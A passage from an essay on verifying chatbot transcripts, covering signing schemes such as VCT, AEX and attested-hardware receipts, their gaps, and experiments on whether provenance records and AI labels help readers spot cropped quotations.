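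A modified version of VCT could show where pairs are missing. VCT computes each pair's hash directly from its text, so a reporter would need to read D and E in full to trace C to the signed root. The software could instead hash each pair's text separately, with a random number to prevent guessing, and build the chain from those hashes. The customer could then hide the text of A and E, and the reporter would still see that one pair came before C and one after D. The proof would also include b, revealing another branch.

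### Discarded answers and second accounts

A court with access to the customer's whole account would find B, because VCT keeps every branch. The court could also count the chats in which the customer had asked the question. If the customer had asked in fifty new chats and deleted forty-nine, the account would still contain forty-nine deletion records, though the court might not be able to read the chatbot's answers in those chats.

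Even access to the whole account may not reveal every attempt, because VCT does not connect one account to another. A customer could make forty-nine attempts on one account and the fiftieth on another. In *Any way to prove API returns to 3rd parties?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one participant raised the same objection to proofs of API answers, saying that someone could run up to 1,000 threads and share only the one they liked.

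The server adds a pair to the account only after the user's device has received it and signed the new root, so a customer with modified software could also read an unwelcome answer and keep it out of the account by refusing to sign. Xing and colleagues do not explain how the server should record such a refusal. A provider could keep its own log of unsigned answers, but the reader would then have to trust that log.

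### Attested hardware and tests of model identity

Neither AEX nor VCT proves which model wrote an answer, though attested hardware comes closer. The provider runs the model in a secure enclave, and the hardware produces a signed report on the software inside. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system in which the user's software first checks this report. The enclave then decrypts the prompt, runs the model and signs the answer.

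*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for receipts from such systems. Each receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the hardware's report. The proposal is an internet-draft, an early document that may never become a standard. Tsyrulnikov warns that the model hash alone does not prove that the enclave loaded that model, and that the other hashes do not prove that the model produced that response to that request. The hardware's report also usually dates from when the software started, not from when the model answered.

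Some smaller services already issue signed receipts. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* describes a network in which every provider signs its responses inside an enclave. NanoGPT's *TEE verification* explains how a reseller offers receipts signed by a gateway called RedPill, and its guide shows how many things can weaken the evidence:

- NanoGPT changes each request before forwarding it, so the receipt covers NanoGPT's version instead of the user's.
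- For some models, RedPill's record contains no hardware evidence about the computer that ran the model.
- In NanoGPT's tests, receipts were gone within a day, so a user who expects a dispute must save them immediately.
- On 19 November 2026, eight of the model listings were unavailable while their enclaves awaited independent verification.

A valid signature is therefore only part of the check. Phala's *Verify signature* tells users to verify the evidence for the computer behind the gateway separately, because on its own a receipt is only the gateway's account of what happened.

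Anyone with access to a service can test which model it runs without the provider's help. Guan describes fingerprinting as sending chosen prompts to a service and using the answers to infer which model is probably behind it, and model equality testing as checking for statistical differences between a service's answers and those of a reference copy. Either method could expose a reseller that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but neither can authenticate an answer from last month. A service can also pass an identity test and still behave differently, for instance because it shortens the context. An AEX signature and an identity test are therefore more useful together, since the signature covers the particular answer and the test covers the service's general behaviour.

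### Whether major providers sign transcripts today

People began asking for signed transcripts soon after ChatGPT became popular. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) used an edited ChatGPT screenshot to argue for signed records. *Feature request to OpenAI share button in ChatGPT* asked the company to sign conversations, and its writer considered the request settled when OpenAI introduced shared links. But shared links didn't settle it, because they carry no signature and can stop working.

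OpenAI still does not appear to sign chat transcripts. Its *Content provenance* lists signed metadata only for images, and its public checking page accepts images, audio files and PDFs but does not mention chat text. In *How can I make my api logs public?*, a forum user wanted to prove that ChatGPT had generated certain trading ideas and was told that no signature or attestation was available.

Claude's API returns a field called "signature", which contains the model's thinking in encrypted form, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. When a developer's software sends thinking blocks back, the API uses this field to verify that Claude generated them. The check covers only the thinking text and happens within the service, so it doesn't give customers a signed transcript they could submit to a court.

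There is less evidence about Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. AEX and VCT are research prototypes, and neither paper reports that a provider has adopted its design.

### Reasons for and against signing

Signing would help a provider disown forgeries. When fake AI Overviews spread in May 2024, Google could only assert that it had never produced them. If every genuine answer came with a signature, Google could ask the accuser to produce it. But a missing signature will prove very little until people routinely keep the signed copies instead of just sharing screenshots.

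Customers could benefit too. *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, asked for a way for outsiders to verify API answers used in research, competitions and audits. Only authorised users of the developer's project can retrieve a stored answer, so its ID is useless to anyone else. Another post, *Feature Request*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies so that resellers could not alter them.

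One participant in the first thread objected that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some belonging to other companies, and that a signing key would be hard to protect there. The author replied that a separate, better-protected service could sign the answers afterwards. That is a good response. The software package *llm_sign* already lets API operators sign chat turns with the certificate that secures their web address.

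The same participant also objected that OpenAI would need a reason to expect more revenue with signing than without it, and this objection is harder to answer. Signed answers would also make it harder for a provider to dispute a damaging quotation. In *Moffatt*, the airline's own email confirmed the chatbot's misleading words, but a signature would have given the passenger similar proof from the start. A provider may also worry that readers will mistake its signature for an endorsement, as some news outlets mistook Grok's "apology" for a statement by xAI.

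Users also have reasons to be cautious. Someone whose private conversation leaks today can say the text is fake. A signature would remove that defence, which could help a blackmailer as much as a court. Xing and colleagues note that some secure messaging systems deliberately preserve deniability, whereas VCT is meant to prevent it. VCT also gives each user a single public key across all devices, so anyone who received two shared excerpts could tell that they came from the same person, even if neither included a name.

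AEX is less intrusive because only the issuer signs, and the signature does not have to identify the user. But an AEX signature cannot show who typed the question. A provider could further reduce the privacy risk by signing a conversation only when the user asks for a copy. To be useful as evidence, the copy would have to include every branch of the conversation or mark where the user had left something out.

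## Experiments on whether provenance information stops people being misled

A signed transcript protects readers only if they look at the record and draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested parts of this process with quotations, photographs and political messages. No published experiment appears to have tested whether provenance information (where something came from and how it has changed) helps people judge quoted chatbot conversations, so applying these results to chatbots involves some guesswork.

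### Quotations out of context

People misled each other with accurate quotations long before chatbots. *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) describes a Republican press aide who in 1996 quoted Al Gore as saying "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had said those words on television, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim, and went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer.

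A complete quotation can also mislead. In 1989 a member of Congress joked that Vice-President Dan Quayle had toured Latin America and regretted not studying Latin at school. Several publications reported the story as true. They left out the context, much as the customer with the coffee machine leaves out the role-play request.

Quotation marks make such errors more likely. According to *Quote … Unquote* (2006), they present the words as an exact copy, and researchers including Matthew McGlone have argued that a direct quotation also seems to reproduce the speaker's intentions. A voter who read the aide's quotation would have concluded that Gore doubted that smoking was dangerous.

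*Quoted Out of Context* (McGlone, 2005) reported that a misleading impression can persist even after people have seen the quotation in its original context. If the same is true of chatbot quotations, publishing the missing prompt later will only partly repair the damage. Research on retracted claims is less consistent. Retracted misinformation often continues to affect how people reason about events, but four experiments found no evidence that it continued to affect their impressions of a person.

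Correspondence bias may be one reason for a lasting effect. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines it as the tendency to infer someone's lasting character from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. For a chatbot, the prompt is a large part of the situation. Someone who read Grok's "heartfelt apology" with the user's request printed above it might still have thought that Grok was sorry. But Gilbert and Malone were writing about judgments of people, and readers may find it easier to accept that a machine wrote what a user asked for.

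Readers may also give one vivid quotation too much weight even when they have better figures. In an experiment by Gaskins, Barabas and Jerit (2020) on news stories that combine opinion polls with quotations from members of the public, the quotations influenced people's attitudes to policies at least as much as the polling figures did. So if a post quotes the answer "60 days" and adds that the other forty-nine answers were 30 days, some readers may still think the shop's chatbot usually says 60.

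### Provenance records on photographs and videos

The most detailed evidence on provenance records comes from pictures. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation of Twitter and had each of them rate nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with a claim about the picture, which measured belief, and how much they trusted the picture to give reliable information.

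They rated the same posts again, this time with a small icon on each picture. Clicking it opened a panel, modelled on the C2PA standard, that listed who had signed the file and how they had edited it. Most of the pictures came from the fact-checking website Snopes, so the researchers knew which claims were true.

The records worked best on pictures combined from several sources to deceive people. Average belief in the false claim about one of these fell from 3.09 to 2.17. For another, which had a national theme and differed between the two countries, it fell from 2.60 to about 1.8. The panel included the original pictures, so participants could see what the forger had combined.

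Genuine pictures with false descriptions were a harder test. One post paired a real photograph of a meteor above a volcano with the false claim that the meteor had fallen in. The photograph was unaltered, so a record of edits could not expose the error. The post resembles a genuine chatbot answer quoted without its prompt. For the two unedited posts in the study's "lifestyle" category, belief rose by 0.21 points on average, but the ratings came no closer to the truth. This would happen if one claim was true, the other was false, and participants came to believe both more.

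### When the record is incomplete or invalid

About half the participants saw some posts with faulty records. An "incomplete" record meant that someone had edited the file with software that did not update the record. An "invalid" one meant that someone had tampered with it. The table shows the average changes on the five-point scales:

| Record | Trust, true claim | Belief, true claim | Trust, false claim | Belief, false claim |
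|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete on every post | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Complete, but faulty on other posts | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

The two increases in the first row were not statistically significant. The rows cover different posts, so it is safer to compare people who saw the same post with different records. For one genuine news picture, participants who saw an incomplete record lowered their belief by 0.43 points more than those who saw a complete one. For another, an invalid record lowered belief by 1.16 points more. But on a deceptive composite, marking the record incomplete made no significant difference, so the large fall in the table probably came from the edits the panel revealed.

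Average belief in true claims with an invalid record fell from about 3.8 to 2.6, so people went from leaning towards believing them to leaning slightly against. Feng and colleagues concluded that participants had confused whether the record was sound with whether the picture was. Readers could easily make the same mistake with chat transcripts. An honest one-sentence quotation can fail a C2PA credential's hash check, and a reader may take the warning as a sign that the person quoting the chatbot lied.

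The wording of the records contributed to the confusion. Participants rated their own understanding at 4.11 out of 5, but one "wasn't sure if invalid meant it failed a check" or that the check itself had gone wrong. Another wanted "incomplete credentials" replaced with "unreliable source", which would have blamed the source when the record was only incomplete. The researchers tried 18 versions of the icon, with four names for the feature, and found no significant differences in belief, trust or understanding.

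Everyone in the study first rated the posts without records, and no group rated them again without records, so some of the change in ratings may have come from seeing the posts twice. Comparisons between people who saw different records avoid this problem. The nine posts also included only two composites, both deceptive, so the results do not show how people would react to a harmless edit such as a watermark or logo.

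### Labels that identify AI text

A label is simpler than a record because it states only who or what produced a message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment on whether that information changes how persuasive a message is. The researchers had GPT-4o write arguments for four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading an argument for it. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

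The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference:

- Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval: 2.89 less to 0.80 more).
- It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (1.73 less to 1.96 more).

The second interval suggests that adding an AI label would remove less than a fifth of the arguments' effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the text was or whether they intended to share it. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced support by about three points compared with the human label.

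Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the arguments before showing them to anyone, so their experiment could not test whether labels help people reject false claims. They also labelled the model an "expert", which may be more flattering than the wording of a legal notice would be. They caution that attitudes to AI may have changed since 2024.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether labels make a message less persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use its advice. Labels can also reduce trust in accurate text. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, cites earlier work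 in which people trusted headlines with an AI label less, even when they were true, because they assumed that AI had written the entire text.

Readers of a quoted chatbot answer usually know it came from AI but lack the prompt and the rest of the context. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues still suggests that readers who learn something about a text's source do not necessarily discount its content.

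### Do readers look at the context?

Participants in the picture study knew the records existed because the researchers had shown them the icon and panel in advance. A few said they would not have noticed the icon otherwise. People scrolling through real posts get no such introduction, so the records would probably affect them less.

A link to the full conversation can change belief much less on average than it does among the readers who open it. Suppose a post about the shop's chatbot includes such a link, and readers who open it lower their belief in the 60-day limit by 40 points out of 100. If one reader in ten opens the link, average belief falls by only four points. The other nine in ten are as misled as before, even though the post discloses the full conversation.

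People who examine the source can recognise selective quotation. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 19 of 21 participants noticed that AI search engines picked out parts of their sources that favoured one side. One participant found that a source had "both pros and cons" while the answer used only the arguments that supported its position. The study was small, relied on participants' comments, and did not measure how often ordinary users check sources. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) found that evidence also helped people whose task was to judge whether information was false.

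Readers can see a note attached to a post without clicking. Feng and colleagues mention Birdwatch, a Twitter programme in which volunteers wrote notes on misleading posts. They also cite research showing that such warnings work best when they appear immediately, next to the content, and identify the exact problem. A note saying "An X user asked Grok to write this apology" would meet all three conditions, whereas a link labelled "view conversation" would leave readers to find the problem themselves. This favours printing the prompt beside a quoted answer, although McGlone's finding is a reason to print it from the start rather than add it later.

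### The nearest tests with chatbots

Early experiments on how people judge chatbot answers have concentrated on whether the answers are true. In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants looked at a smartphone screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The experiment varied whether the answer was correct and whether it carried indicators of how factual it was. It did not vary whether the conversation was genuine or complete, and there were no earlier turns to remove because the screenshot showed a single question and answer.

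*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people trace a chatbot's claim about a dataset back to the steps of its analysis. The first experiment used only correct claims, so it could test whether citations increase confidence but not whether they expose mistakes. A second experiment added incorrect claims. These citations show how a chatbot reached its answer, but a reader of a cropped conversation needs to know what the user asked the chatbot to do.

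In a third experiment, reported in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people rated the author of a text on qualities such as competence and likability, before and after learning what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited. The experiment did not measure whether they believed what the text said.

The picture study is therefore still the best available guide to how readers would use a signed transcript, but text is harder to check. Readers who see the original photographs beside a composite can tell at once what the forger changed. A reader of a long transcript has to find the relevant prompt and work out how it affected the answer, and might miss a role-play request made twenty turns earlier even if the record is complete.

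### Could a badge make a cropped conversation more convincing?

Suppose a chatbot provider displays an "authentic" badge beside any excerpt it has signed. If the customer crops out the role-play request and shares only the answer about 60 days, the badge is still accurate, because the chatbot did write those words. But a reader could easily take the badge to mean that the quotation is fair or that the shop accepts returns for 60 days.

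The University of Maryland's *News Articles from Reputable Sources Can Be Reframed to Support Misleading Information* (2025) describes how people use genuine headlines from credible outlets to support false stories on social media. The outlets' reputations may make the stories more convincing, but the study examined what people posted and did not measure what readers believed.

Some results from the picture study suggest that a badge would have the same effect. One participant wrote that seeing reputable news organisations named as the creators of pictures "greatly helped me determine if they were real". Others wanted green icons for trustworthy pictures and red ones for untrustworthy ones, although the icon described only the state of the record. People also rated the same posts with complete records slightly higher when other posts had faulty records, by 0.08 points for trust and 0.09 points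 for belief. A badge may therefore become more persuasive once readers are used to seeing warnings elsewhere.

But these gains were small. When every post had a complete record, trust in posts with true claims did not rise significantly. In the label experiment, naming a human policy expert as the author did not make the arguments significantly more persuasive than naming an AI. On this evidence, a badge would probably make people only slightly more likely to believe a cropped conversation, while a warning could make them considerably less likely to believe an honest quotation with a faulty record. Both predictions could be wrong for chatbots, particularly if the badge carries the name of a well-known AI company.

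The label's wording could reduce the risk. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that valid credentials can document how a file was made but do not verify that a pictured event happened. For a chat, "The provider signed this excerpt; earlier messages are missing" would be more useful than "authentic". The provider can display that sentence only if its system tracks the gaps, which the published version of VCT does not do for recipients.

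A badge can also do harm if the system behind it is insecure. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the C2PA specifications and concluded that they fail to achieve their stated security goals. They warn that C2PA may mislead people who rely on it too early, and advise against using it yet for journalism or legal evidence. If a forger can obtain a valid badge, readers who have learned to trust badges may be worse off than readers who never saw one.

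### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the badge directly with the coffee-machine dispute. They would show participants one of three conversations, each with or without a badge, which makes six groups. The shop's real limit is 30 days in all of them:

| Conversation | What participants see | What the badge opens | Did the chatbot write "60 days"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | A question about returns and the answer "60 days" | Nothing, because the forger copied a picture of a badge | No |
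| Cropped | The same question and answer | A signed copy of the same excerpt | Yes, after a role-play request |
| Full | The role-play request, the question and the answer | A signed copy of the whole chat | Yes, after a role-play request |

Readers can tell the forged conversations from the cropped ones only by clicking the badge, so the researchers should run the experiment on a working imitation of a social media site and record who clicks. This would also show how many readers check a badge without being told to.

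Participants would rate, on separate scales from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the chatbot wrote the words and how likely it is to say "60 days" to an ordinary customer who simply asks about returns. A badge should raise the first rating for the cropped conversation, because the words are authentic. If it also raises the second, it has added undue trust. A single question about "trust" would mix up the two effects.

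The experiment also needs honest quotations, for instance from a shop whose chatbot correctly tells everyone 60 days. Otherwise a participant who disbelieved everything would get a perfect score. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) deals with this by measuring a "discernment gap", the difference between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. Its participants each rated seven true claims and thirteen false ones.

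An honest quotation and a cropped one can look the same, even after a reader has clicked a plain "authentic" badge. Such a badge can make readers believe both quotations more or both less, but it cannot help them tell the two apart. The researchers should therefore add groups that see a more informative badge, one that says "earlier messages are missing" on the cropped conversation and "complete conversation" on the honest one. If the wording works, the gap between the two conversations' ratings should widen.

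The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the difference between the groups' averages. The other two numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If s is 30 points and the study must detect a five-point difference, each group needs about 565 people, or 3,390 for all six. Testing whether the badge adds five points more to a cropped conversation than to a full one would take twice as many people per group, because it means comparing two differences. The researchers would also need conversations on several subjects, because a result about coffee machines may not apply to medical advice or politics.

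A final stage could apply McGlone's question to chatbots by testing whether a false impression outlasts its correction. After the cropped groups had given their ratings, the researchers would show them the missing role-play request and ask them to rate again. The false impression would have persisted if their ratings remained higher than those of people who had seen the request from the start.
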